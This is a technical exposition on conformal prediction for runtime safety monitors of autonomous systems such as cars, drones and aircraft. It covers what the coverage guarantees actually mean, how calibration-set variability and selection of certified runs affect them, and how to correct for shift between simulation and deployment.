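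Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, give each course, or mode, a separate interval. They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise step by step into a realistic sample, to generate many possible trajectories from the current state, and a classifier sorts these by mode. For each mode, the monitor takes the 5% and 95% quantiles of the generated robustness values and corrects them with a $C$ calibrated only on recorded runs of that mode. The 90% guarantee then applies to each mode separately, so accurate predictions for common modes can't make up for bad ones in a rare mode.

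The diffusion model generates trajectories, not robustness values, so a new specification again requires only recalibration. This matters at a crossroads, where the specification can change during the drive. When a pedestrian comes into view, the rule "keep a safe distance from the pedestrian" is added, and a second generative model produces the pedestrian's possible movements.

The mode is not known in advance. If the car can still choose its turn, the separate intervals show which choices are safe. If someone else makes the choice, the monitor can certify the run only when the intervals of all possible modes are above zero.

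The experiments compared the total width of the separate intervals with that of one interval for all modes together:

| Test case | One interval, width | Separate intervals, total width | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| Crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
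| Crossroads, both rules plus a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

In the three cases where the robustness values form separate clusters, splitting the interval reduced the total width by about 43% to 53%. For the rule on distance from the other car, splitting increased the width by 18%. Every test run met this rule whichever way the car went, so there was no gap between safe and unsafe clusters to exclude.

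Three modes in the table reached only 86% to 88% coverage, although Cairoli and colleagues describe the coverage as always meeting the 90% target in each mode. Two of those three are the rarely used routes through the room with obstacles. Splitting the calibration set by mode leaves few runs for a rare mode, and at $\delta = 0.1$ each mode needs at least nine for a finite $C$. The generated trajectories also have to include the rare routes often enough to give usable quantiles. When they don't, the interval for that mode becomes infinitely wide and the monitor cannot certify it.

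## Reading the guarantee correctly

The direct and indirect methods both produce a lower bound on robustness that holds "with probability at least $1-\delta$". This probability is an average over many runs and many calibration sets. The bound can hold less often for one calibration set, one road situation or the certified runs alone. So if $\delta$ is 0.05 and the bound for a car is above zero, that car doesn't necessarily have at least a 95% chance of staying in its lane.

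### What the average covers

The proof of split conformal prediction treats the new run's score and all the calibration scores as random. The 95% therefore applies to repetitions of the whole procedure, in which engineers record 200 fresh calibration runs, compute $C$, start one new run and check whether its bound holds. In the long run, the bound holds in at least 95% of repetitions. Statisticians call this marginal coverage, and Lindemann and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that their guarantees are marginal.

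In practice, engineers calibrate once and use the same $C$ for every later run. The operator has also seen part of the run by the time the verdict arrives. Two other kinds of coverage describe these situations:

| Kind of coverage | Calibration set | States observed so far | Does split conformal prediction guarantee $1-\delta$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | random | random | yes |
| Calibration-conditional | fixed | random | only roughly, unless engineers choose a higher rank |
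| Observation-conditional | random | fixed | no |

A test of marginal coverage needs a new calibration set for every test run. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues does this for a simulated robot that must reach two places whose positions it measures only with noisy sensors. Over 500 repetitions, the sensor error stayed within its bound 96.3% of the time with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone moves these figures by about one percentage point either way.

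### The coverage of one calibration set

If a set of 200 recordings happens to contain few bad predictions, $C$ will be too small for every run until the engineers recalibrate. How often this happens and how severe it is do not depend on the predictor or the system.

To see why, replace each score by its percentile in the true distribution of scores, which is unknown but fixed. If runs are independent and scores never tie, the percentiles of the $K$ calibration scores are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The percentile of $C$ is the share of future runs with scores at or below $C$, which is the coverage. So the coverage of a calibration set has the same distribution as the $p$-th smallest of $K$ evenly spread random numbers, a Beta distribution:

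$$\text{coverage given the calibration set} \sim \text{Beta}(p,\; K+1-p).$$

*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) contains this short proof. The proof requires independent runs, whereas marginal coverage requires only exchangeable ones. As before, ties can only raise the coverage.

For $K = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $p$ is 191 and the distribution is Beta(191, 10). Its mean and standard deviation are

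$$\frac{191}{201} \approx 0.950 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{191 \times 10}{201^2 \times 202}} \approx 0.015.$$

About 45% of calibration sets of this size give a coverage below 95%, and about 4% give one below 92%. Larger sets narrow the spread:

| Calibration runs $K$ | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(19, 1) | 4.8 points | 85.4% to 99.7% |
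| 200 | Beta(191, 10) | 1.5 points | 92.3% to 97.3% |
| 1,000 | Beta(951, 50) | 0.7 points | 93.8% to 96.1% |
| 5,680 | Beta(5397, 284) | 0.3 points | 94.5% to 95.5% |

The average coverage is at least 95% in every row. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the ordinary guarantee as controlling only the mean of the coverage distribution, while the lower tail shows how often an unlucky calibration set gives low coverage. With 19 runs, the minimum for a finite bound, about one calibration set in seven gives coverage below 90%.

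### Why 92 out of 100 is unsurprising

In the CARLA experiment, the direct bound for the barrier controller under the recovery rule held in 92 of 100 test runs. The target was 95%, but two sources of chance affect the count. One is the spread between calibration sets, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 runs in 100. The other is the draw of the 100 test runs. Even if the coverage were exactly 95%, the number of successes would vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Together they give

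$$\sqrt{1.5^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 2.7,$$

so 92 is little more than one standard deviation below the expected 95. The exact probability of 92 or fewer successes, from the Beta distribution combined with binomial sampling, is 16.5%, or about one in six. The experiment also produced four such counts. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of them would be 92 or lower would be about 51%. They are not fully independent, because both rules used the same drives, but a single 92 among four results is no evidence against the theorem.

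Likewise, the two counts of 95 do not show that the coverage is 95%, because a hundred test runs can hardly distinguish 92% coverage from 95%. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), the sampling error becomes negligible at a million test points or more. That many points are feasible for a formula that is quick to evaluate, but not for a driving simulator that runs in real time.

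Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, they should have drawn a new calibration set for every test run. They kept one fixed because redrawing is impractical and, with enough calibration data, unnecessary. This argument is good for the aircraft experiment, which has 5,680 calibration runs and a spread of 0.3 percentage points, but weaker for the car experiment, which has only 200 runs.

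### Paying for confidence in the calibration set

Engineers who will use one $C$ for years can require more than good average coverage. They can choose a second failure probability, $\beta$, for the calibration and require that, with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the coverage for future runs is at least $1-\delta$. They only have to change the rank $p$.

Suppose $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05. Call a score "large" if it lies above the true 95th percentile, which happens in 5% of runs. The coverage is below 95% exactly when $C$ is below that percentile, which requires that at most $200-p$ of the calibration scores are large. Among 200 runs, the probability of at most five large scores is 6.2%, and of at most four is 2.6%. Only the second probability is below $\beta$, so engineers set $200-p$ to 4 and take the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st.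 With $\beta = 0.01$, they would take the 197th.

Formulas that avoid this calculation go back to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives two. Both raise the quantile level above $1-\delta$ by an amount that depends on $\varepsilon = \ln(1/\beta)/K$. The simpler one adds $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. The other, which is better for small $\delta$, adds $\sqrt{2\delta\varepsilon} + 2\varepsilon$.

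These formulas are convenient but wasteful at the sample sizes of the car experiment:

| Way of choosing the rank, $\delta = \beta = 0.05$ | $K = 200$ | $K = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average guarantee only | 191 | 951 |
| Exact Beta calculation | 196 | 962 |
| Formula for small $\delta$ | no finite bound | 975 |
| Simpler formula | no finite bound | 990 |

The exact calculation needs at least 59 runs for a finite bound, compared with 19 for the ordinary guarantee. With 200 runs, moving from the 191st to the 196th score raises the average coverage to 97.5%. This also widens the margin, so the monitor certifies fewer runs.

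The split method is unusual in allowing this so easily. When *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) appeared, no comparable finite-sample result existed for other distribution-free methods, such as those that use the same data for training and calibration.

### Certified runs can fail more often than 5%

Even with a good calibration set, the theorem directly limits only how often the bound fails among *all* runs, but the operator wants to know how often certified runs violate the specification.

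Suppose a car makes 1,000 runs. In 900 of them, it drives close to the edge of its lane, the predicted robustness is 0.05, and the prediction overestimates the true robustness by at most 0.1. In the other 100, the car is in the middle of the lane and the predicted robustness is 1.0. It stays there in 50 of these runs, as predicted, but in the other 50 it hits a patch of ice that could not be predicted from the observed states, and leaves the lane. The prediction error is therefore at most 0.1 in 950 runs, so suppose that calibration gives $C = 0.1$. The monitor then certifies only the 100 runs in the middle of the lane, and the car leaves the lane in 50 of them, even though the bound held in 95% of all runs, as the engineers required.

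The arithmetic behind this is short. A certified run can violate the specification only if its bound fails, which happens in at most a share $\delta$ of all runs. If the monitor certifies a share $q$ of all runs, then

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{P(\text{certified and violation})}{P(\text{certified})} \leq \frac{\delta}{q}.$$

| Share of runs that the monitor certifies | Largest possible share of violations among them, $\delta = 0.05$ |
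|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 100% |

These are upper limits. The real rate is often far lower, because a bound can fail without any violation. If the bound is 0.5 and the true robustness is 0.4, the bound has failed but the car is well inside its lane. There is reason to expect the bound to fail more often among certified runs than among the rest, because the monitor selects runs with high predicted robustness, and a prediction can be high because it is too optimistic. If the size of the prediction error is unrelated to the predicted robustness, however, the bound fails no more often among certified runs, and the common reading of the certificate is right.

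Engineers can measure the violation rate among certified runs directly by fixing the monitor and using test runs that played no part in training or calibration. If 5% of certified runs violated the specification, the probability that 59 certified test runs all met it would be only $0.95^{59} \approx 4.8\%$. So 59 certified runs without a violation are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. If the monitor certifies one run in ten, collecting 59 certified runs takes about 590 test runs. The number of certified runs also matters when reading published results, because a single violation in 100 test runs is a rate of 1% if the monitor certified all of them but 5% if it certified only 20.

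### How the published theorems are worded

The two theorems of Lindemann and colleagues are easy to read in the stronger sense. Under the theorem for the direct method, the system meets the specification with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the predicted robustness exceeds $C$. The theorem for the indirect method has the same form, but its condition is that the worst-case robustness is positive. Since the monitor checks the condition on the run in progress, the natural interpretation is that a run that passes has at least a 95% chance of success when $\delta = 0.05$.

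According to a footnote in the same paper, all its probabilities are unconditional. Taken literally, that makes the sentence odd, because a check on a single run can't raise the unconditional probability of meeting a specification to 0.95. That probability is one number for the whole system, such as the 0.5 in the simulated example with the limits of 0 and 3.

The problem is in the last step of the proof. The earlier steps correctly show that the lower bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The last step assumes $\rho^{\phi}(\hat{x},\tau_0) > C$ and concludes that the true robustness is positive with probability at least $1-\delta$. This would be valid if the predicted robustness exceeded $C$ in every run, but it varies from run to run, and selecting the runs in which it is high changes the probability. The proof does show that **at most a share $\delta$ of all runs are certified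 but violate the specification**. The paper's experiments test this correct version, because they count the runs in which "certified" implies "specification met".

The 2022 monitor by Cairoli and colleagues, which predicts quantiles of the robustness, has a similar gap. They set out to find an interval that contains the robustness with the chosen probability *given the current state*, but conformalised quantile regression guarantees this only on average over states, as their background section specifies. Their experiments show why the average is not enough. They define a false positive as a state that the monitor classifies as safe although its simulated futures make it unsafe or uncertain. For the two anaesthesia rules, false positives made up 2.5% and 1.0% of all test states and accounted for every plainly wrong verdict. Their share of the states classified as safe must be at least as high.

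### Why no method can guarantee 95% for every situation

Ideally, the bound would hold with probability 95% given exactly the states the operator has just seen. A bound that holds 95% of the time on average may not do this. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, a car's bound could fail in 1% of runs on dry roads and 21% of runs on wet ones, and the average failure rate would still be 5% if one run in five is on a wet road.

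Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can give the ideal guarantee for all distributions. Measured states are continuous, so the exact history of the present run almost certainly does not occur in the calibration set. Without assumptions, the system could behave completely differently after this history than after all its neighbours, and the recordings would look the same whether it did or not. A method that has to be right in both cases must therefore allow for almost any outcome. Barber and colleagues restate this result as an expected prediction interval length that is infinite at almost every such history. For a monitor, this corresponds to a lower bound of minus infinity.

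Histories that recur with positive probability are exempt. For example, if a delivery robot always starts from one of five docks and the monitor uses only which dock it started from, engineers can calibrate for each dock separately.

Barber and colleagues considered the weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. A simple way to meet it is to calibrate for 99.5% coverage overall. Failures then affect at most 0.5% of cases, and even if all of them fall into one group with a 10% share, the failure rate there is $0.005/0.10 = 5\%$. Their main theorem shows that no method can meet the requirement with substantially shorter intervals on average. Protecting all such groups at once therefore means, in effect, calibrating for a tenfold smaller failure probability. For a monitor, this requires at least 199 calibration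 runs instead of 19, and a wider margin.

Extra assumptions can get around these results. For instance, if the system behaves similarly after similar histories, a method can learn from neighbouring runs, and its coverage approaches the target as the data grow. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès (2024) that instead assumes the scores come from a mixture of distributions. But the guarantee then depends on the assumption, whereas conformal prediction was appealing because it needed no assumption about the distribution's form.

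### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Engineers can get a separate coverage guarantee for each group that matters if they choose the groups before they look at the calibration scores. For example, they could divide the calibration runs into wet and dry roads and compute a separate $C$ for each. Within each group, the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the usual proof gives 95% coverage for each.

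This multiplies the data needed. Two road conditions, two kinds of road and three speed ranges make 12 groups, which need at least $12 \times 19 = 228$ calibration runs at $\delta = 0.05$, and more if some groups are rare. The guarantee is again an average within each group. If failures occur mainly on bends at night and "wet" includes both day and night, a group's average can meet the guarantee even though failures are frequent at night.

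Groups can also overlap. A drive may be wet, at night and on a bend, and engineers may want 95% coverage for each of these conditions. Barber and colleagues compute a quantile for every group on the list, at a slightly raised level, and use the largest one among the groups that include the new case. The intervals stay close to the shortest possible length as long as the list is simple relative to the amount of data. If the groups on the list can divide the data in almost any way, the intervals become as long as those needed to protect all groups.

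Grouping runs by predicted robustness may be the most useful choice for a monitor, because it addresses the selection of certified runs. Engineers fix a threshold, say 0.5, and calibrate only on runs whose predicted robustness is above it. If the resulting $C$ is below 0.5, the monitor certifies the whole group, and the group's violation rate is at most the bound's failure rate in that group. This again leaves fewer runs for calibration. If 10% of 200 calibration runs are above the threshold, 20 remain, and $C$ is the largest of their scores. Coverage then averages 20/21 across calibration sets, but it is below about 86% for one set in twenty.

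When a system has several distinct possible futures, the monitor by Cairoli and colleagues groups runs by what happens later, such as whether the car turns left or right. This corresponds to what Vovk describes as conditioning on the label, which is unknown at prediction time, rather than on the object, which is known. A guarantee for left turns is valid for all cars that go on to turn left, but it does not give the operator a probability for a car that has not yet turned.

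### Bounds that change with the state

Instead of seeking separate guarantees, engineers can accept only the average guarantee and widen the margin where predictions are worse, as the direct method's scaled scores and predicted quantiles do. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists such adaptive scores, and schemes that weight calibration samples by their similarity to the new one, among the methods that have improved coverage for particular inputs in experiments. The improvement is not guaranteed.

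Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions and give each region a fixed error bound. They apply this offline to perception errors, the difference between a car's actual position and the position its camera network estimates. They argue that such errors often depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera image blurs at high speed regardless of when the car reaches that speed.

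Each region $i$ gets a failure probability $\alpha_i$, and these add up to the total $\delta$. A run's score in a region is its largest perception error there, and the region's bound $\eta_i$ is the usual quantile of these scores. A run normally passes through several regions, so the bounds must all hold at once, and the union bound ensures this with probability at least $1-\delta$. Geng and colleagues choose the region boundaries with a genetic algorithm and compute the final bounds from runs not used in that search. A genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines and randomly alters the best candidates.

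They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulated car too weak to climb a hill without first rolling back for momentum. A network estimated its position from blurred images. The researchers used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. From the error bounds and the known equations of motion, they calculated the range of positions the car could reach at each of 90 steps. The comparison was with step weights found by the optimisation method of Cleaveland and colleagues:

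| Error bounds | Total width of the reachable ranges | Test coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Step weights, best result | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Seven regions made the ranges 21% narrower than the best result with step weights, but two regions made them much wider. Most of the computing time goes into following every way the car can cross between regions.

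The guarantee remains an average over whole runs. For each region, Geng and colleagues limit the fraction of all runs that enter the region and exceed the bound there. With seven equal shares, this limit, $\alpha_i$, is about 0.7%. If only 5% of runs enter a region, the guarantee alone would allow the bound to fail in up to $0.007/0.05 = 14\%$ of them. Taking the quantile only over the calibration runs that entered the region lowers the limit for entering runs to 0.7%, but a finite bound then requires at least 139 such calibration runs.

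## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Every guarantee so far, including the separate ones for groups and regions, assumes that the current run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Engineers often record calibration runs in a simulator, where they can repeat a drive hundreds of times without risk, but the deployed car has real tyres, a real camera and real traffic around it. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues cite this gap between simulation and reality as one reason calibration scores and new scores may not be exchangeable.

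### How a shift breaks the guarantee

The proof of the split conformal guarantee assumes that the new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among all $K+1$ scores. If forecasts are less accurate in deployment, the new score tends to rank higher and exceeds $C$ more often than planned. For example, if the scores are normally distributed around zero and their standard deviation grows by a quarter, a bound at the old 95% quantile holds in only about 91% of runs. Simulating more runs would not help, because it would only estimate the old quantile more precisely.

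A change in the behaviour of other agents has the same effect, even if the car and the road stay the same. A predictor that learned from cautious drivers will be less accurate among aggressive ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a drone that deliberately ignores its swarm's common control strategy. Its neighbours react to it, so their trajectories change too. Engineers can also cause a shift by updating the controller, and the monitor can cause one by intervening (see "Running the monitor throughout an operation").

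Not every difference is harmful. If predictions become more accurate in deployment, the old bound still holds, although it is wider than necessary.

### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Robust conformal prediction keeps the old calibration runs but takes a higher quantile of their scores. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues introduced it in *Robust Validation* (2020), and Zhao and colleagues applied it to runtime monitors in 2023. It assumes that the distribution of deployment runs, $\mathcal{D}$, differs from the distribution of calibration runs, $\mathcal{D}_0$, by no more than a known amount $\varepsilon$. The measure of difference is an f-divergence. Let $r(x)$ be the factor by which a trajectory $x$ is more likely in deployment than in calibration. The f-divergence is the average of $f(r(x))$ over calibration runs,

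$$D_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_0}\big[f(r(x))\big],$$

for a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. If the two distributions are identical, $r(x)$ is always 1 and the divergence is zero.

Choosing $f(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}|z-1|$ gives the total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.03, an event that happens in 5% of calibration runs happens in at most 8% of deployment runs.

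The correction for total variation follows in two steps. First, engineers choose $C$ so that one more run from the *calibration* distribution would have a score of at most $C$ with probability at least $1-\delta+\varepsilon$. Second, "the score is at most $C$" is an event, so for any fixed $C$ its probability in deployment is lower by at most $\varepsilon$. Averaged over calibration sets, it is at least

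$$(1-\delta+\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1-\delta.$$

With the usual "+1" adjustment, the quantile level and the rank are

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{K}\Big)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

This is ordinary conformal prediction with the failure probability $\delta-\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$. The minimum number of calibration runs therefore rises to $(1-\delta+\varepsilon)/(\delta-\varepsilon)$. In the lane example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and 200 calibration runs, the effect is:

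| Allowed shift $\varepsilon$ | Minimum $K$ for a finite bound | Rank of $C$ among 200 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 191 |
| 0.02 | 33 | 195 |
| 0.03 | 49 | 197 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.045 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.049 | 999 | no finite bound |
| 0.05 or more | impossible | no finite bound |

The last row applies however many runs engineers record. If they know only that the shift is at most $\varepsilon$, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of deployment runs could have errors of any size. When $\varepsilon$ is as large as $\delta$, those runs alone could account for the entire allowed failure probability, so no finite margin is safe.

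Other f-divergences lead to different limits. The correction for an f-divergence uses a function $g(\beta)$, the lowest probability an event can have in deployment if its probability in calibration is $\beta$. For total variation, $g(\beta) = \max(0, \beta-\varepsilon)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has $f(z) = z \ln z$, always allows a finite bound, given enough calibration runs. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.05, engineers have to calibrate for a failure probability of about 0.8%, which takes at least 123 runs.

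That better limit relies on a stronger assumption. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if deployment includes any kind of run that could not occur in calibration. Suppose that pedestrians cross the road in 3% of deployment runs, but the simulator used for calibration has no pedestrians. The total variation distance is then at least 0.03 and can still give a bound, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite.

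### From trajectories to scores

Zhao and colleagues state their assumption for whole trajectories, but the correction above needs a limit on the shift in the scores. The assumption implies such a limit by the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the f-divergence between them.

For total variation, this holds because every event about the score corresponds to an event about the trajectory. For instance, "the score is above 0.5" means that the trajectory belongs to the set of trajectories with scores above 0.5. The total variation distance between two trajectory distributions is the largest difference in probability over all events about the trajectory. Events about the score are only some of these, so the distance between the score distributions can be no larger.

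This works for the direct score and for the indirect method's state-level and predicate-level scores, provided that the predictor and the specification stay the same. It also accounts for a predictor that performs worse under new conditions, because the function includes the prediction error.

However, the distance between trajectories can be far larger than the distance between scores, and a limit on the trajectory distance may then be useless. The altitude example in the next subsection shows how large the difference can be.

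### The noisy-altitude example

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues built a test case with a known shift. They simulated one flight of an F-16 and generated more trajectories by adding independent normal noise to the altitude at every step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 in the calibration runs and 3.5 in the deployment runs. The specification required an altitude of at least 60 feet from step 0 to step 105. At step 100, a neural network predicted the remaining five steps.

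The failure probability was $\delta = 0.2$, and there were 2,000 calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift in the scores as $\varepsilon = 0.142$. The corrected level is

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{2000}\Big)(1-0.2+0.142) \approx 0.942,$$

so $C$ is the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. They repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with new calibration runs and 100 new test runs:

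| Method | 80% coverage without the correction? | 80% coverage with the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | no | yes |
| Indirect, state level | yes | yes |
| Indirect, predicate level | yes | yes |

The indirect methods kept their coverage without the correction because they are more conservative, which left enough margin to offset the shift. The theory does not guarantee that this margin will always be enough.

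The correction is possible here only because a single score covers all five steps. The original indirect method divides $\delta$ among the steps, which leaves $0.2/5 = 0.04$ for each. The required level would then be $1-0.04+0.142 = 1.102$. Because this is above 1, no such quantile exists, regardless of the number of calibration runs.

The theorem's assumption about whole trajectories would also have ruled out the correction. The total variation distance between the two noise distributions is about 0.074 for a single altitude reading, but about 0.74 over all 106 steps, far above $\delta$, because the noise level is much easier to infer from a long recording than from one reading. Someone shown one complete trajectory, equally likely to come from either distribution, could identify its source with about 87% accuracy. The value of 0.142 is valid for the proof, which uses only the distribution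 of the scores, but it applies only to this predictor, specification and checking time.

A simplified calculation shows how much the correction costs. Suppose that the score is a single normal altitude error and the calibration set is so large that its quantiles are exact. For a target of 80%, the margins and the resulting coverage in deployment would be:

| Choice of margin | Quantile level | Margin in feet | Coverage in deployment |
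|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.800 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Exactly sufficient | 0.837 | 2.9 | 80% |
| Total variation, $\varepsilon = 0.074$ | 0.874 | 3.4 | 84% |

The correction is larger than necessary because total variation allows for the worst possible change, while the actual change only stretches the distribution. The proof needs only events of the form "the score is at most $C$", so setting $\varepsilon$ to the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions would reduce the correction. In this calculation that gap is 0.037, which gives a level of 0.837, almost exactly what is needed.

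### Swarms of drones

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues extended the robust monitor from single systems to groups. They simulated swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones that flew past 14 obstacles while keeping a constant distance from their neighbours. Deployment differed from calibration only in the swarm's reference speed, which was 5.9 instead of 6. The monitor made its check at step 50 and predicted every drone's position up to step 120.

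STL has no operators for relations between drones, so the specifications use spatio-temporal reach and escape logic (STREL), which adds spatial operators. One of them, "somewhere within distance $d$", is the spatial counterpart of "eventually" and takes the largest robustness among all the drones that a message can reach within that distance.

The specification required drone 1 to avoid the ground and the obstacles, reach the far end of the course and stay in contact with an observer on the ground. The observer could communicate only with drones at a height of 50 metres or less, so at every step drone 1 had to be within that limit or able to pass a message to a drone that was. All messages between drones went through drone 2, and their travel time, which was proportional to distance, could not exceed 6 seconds.

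The estimated shift was 0.140 for 5 drones, 0.077 for 7 and 0.145 for 10, and the failure probability was again 0.2. Each of 50 repetitions used 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs. With 5 drones, the uncorrected direct method had less than 80% coverage, while both corrected indirect methods had more.

A speed change of less than 2% had such a large effect because the position errors are systematic. The network was trained on swarms flying at speed 6, so it predicts positions too far ahead for the slower drones, and the error grows with every predicted step. An earlier test in the same simulator, with an ordinary STL specification for a single drone, gave an even larger estimate of 0.172, which left only $0.2 - 0.172 = 0.028$ as the failure probability for calibration.

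A comparison of three predictors used five drones, a target of 70% and a shift of 0.217, the largest of the estimates for the three networks:

| Predictor | Accuracy of the position forecasts | Coverage, direct method | Coverage, both indirect methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long short-term memory network | similar to the convolutional network | 78% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | slightly the best | 69% | 100% |
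| Transformer | clearly the worst | 87% | 100% |

These figures come from one experiment with 100 test runs, so chance could easily explain the gap between the 69% and the target. The 69% also shows that the correction was not excessive for the convolutional network. The corrected quantile level was about 0.92, so the same bound would have held in roughly 92% of runs at the original speed. The transformer's high coverage is not an advantage, because its inaccurate forecasts led to the lowest and least informative robustness bounds.

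Zhao and colleagues also measured the computing time, excluding the time to generate the forecasts:

| Method | Calibration, 5 drones | Calibration, 10 drones | One runtime check, 5 drones | One runtime check, 10 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 s | 47.0 s | 0.05 s | 0.09 s |
| Indirect, state level | 0.09 s | 0.18 s | 3.1 s | 7.8 s |
| Indirect, predicate level | 11.4 s | 22.9 s | 0.09 s | 0.19 s |

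The state-level method's worst-case searches take several seconds at runtime, a delay that could make the verdict useless to a swarm in flight.

The proof for the indirect methods has a gap in this setting. It assumes that raising the value of every predicate never lowers the robustness of the whole specification. That is true in STL, but in STREL the drones' positions also determine which of them can communicate. Suppose drone 1 is above 50 metres and drone 2 is below, at a predicted distance that a message covers in 5.8 seconds. If the message actually needs 6.2 seconds because the drones are farther apart, drone 1 has lost contact even though both heights are exactly as predicted. Engineers could close the gap by counting only links that stay short enough for every position within the error radii. The direct method does not need this repair because it calibrates the robustness of the whole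 specification.

### Where the size of the shift comes from

The guarantee depends on how accurately $\varepsilon$ is estimated. In both of their papers, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from runs of the deployed system. They computed the scores of several hundred runs from each distribution, fitted a smooth density curve to each set and measured half the area between the two curves. They did this for the direct, state-level and predicate-level scores and used the largest result.

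Engineers who use an estimate obtained this way as $\varepsilon$ have no guarantee that the true shift is smaller. The estimate varies with the sample, and smoothing both densities tends to hide real differences between them.

A more basic objection is that engineers with enough deployment runs to estimate $\varepsilon$ can usually calibrate on those runs directly. The drone study had 500 of them, and ordinary conformal prediction needs only 19 for a finite bound at $\delta = 0.05$. Direct calibration would need no correction and would give a tighter bound. Zhao and colleagues say that they estimate $\varepsilon$ only to validate the method. They suggest that in practice engineers treat it as a tuning parameter, as in robust control, where a controller has to tolerate modelling errors up to a chosen size.

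Engineers can sometimes justify a bound on the total variation distance without any deployment runs. Suppose they know from weather records that at most 2% of drives will take place on ice, and they are confident that the other drives resemble the calibration runs. The distance is then at most 0.02, whatever happens on the ice. This argument works only when the new conditions are rare, so it does not cover a small change that affects every run, such as the drones' lower speed.

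Engineers can also turn the question round and ask how large a shift a certificate would survive. Take again the case in which 196 of the 200 calibration scores are below run A's predicted robustness. The direct method then certifies run A as long as the rank of $C$ is at most 196, which means

$$\varepsilon \leq \frac{196}{201} - 0.95 \approx 0.025.$$

An operator can accept the certificate if they consider a shift of 2.5 percentage points implausible, but not if they expect a larger one.

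### Weighting the calibration runs

Two other approaches replace the limit on the shift with information from deployment:

| Approach | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Robust conformal prediction | a shift of at most $\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon < \delta$ for total variation | coverage of $1-\delta$, averaged over runs and calibration sets |
| Weighting by likelihood ratios | the same history leads to the same distribution of futures, and the ratios are known | coverage of $1-\delta$, averaged over runs and calibration sets |
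| Online adaptation | the true robustness becomes known after each run | a long-run failure share close to $\delta$ |

Weighting suits covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs to a prediction changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. For a monitor, the input is the history observed so far, and the outcome is the rest of the run. More frequent night drives can be a covariate shift if the history shows that it is night. Worn tyres usually are not, because the car now behaves differently after the same history.

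Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues developed the method in 2019. It weights each calibration run by its likelihood ratio, the factor by which the run's history is more likely in deployment than in calibration. It also gives the new run a weight and sets that run's score to infinity. $C$ is the smallest score for which the runs with scores at or below it hold at least $1-\delta$ of the total weight.

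Suppose 40 of the 200 calibration drives in the lane example were on wet roads, but 60% of drives in deployment are. If the histories are otherwise alike, each wet drive has a weight of $0.6/0.2 = 3$ and each dry drive has a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$. The calibration drives have a total weight of 200, and a new wet drive raises the total to 203. Calibration scores at or below $C$ must have at least 95% of that total, or 192.85, which leaves a weight of at most $200 - 192.85 = 7.15$ for scores above $C$. If the largest scores all come from wet drives, only two can be above $C$, so $C$ is the 198th smallest score instead of the 191st.

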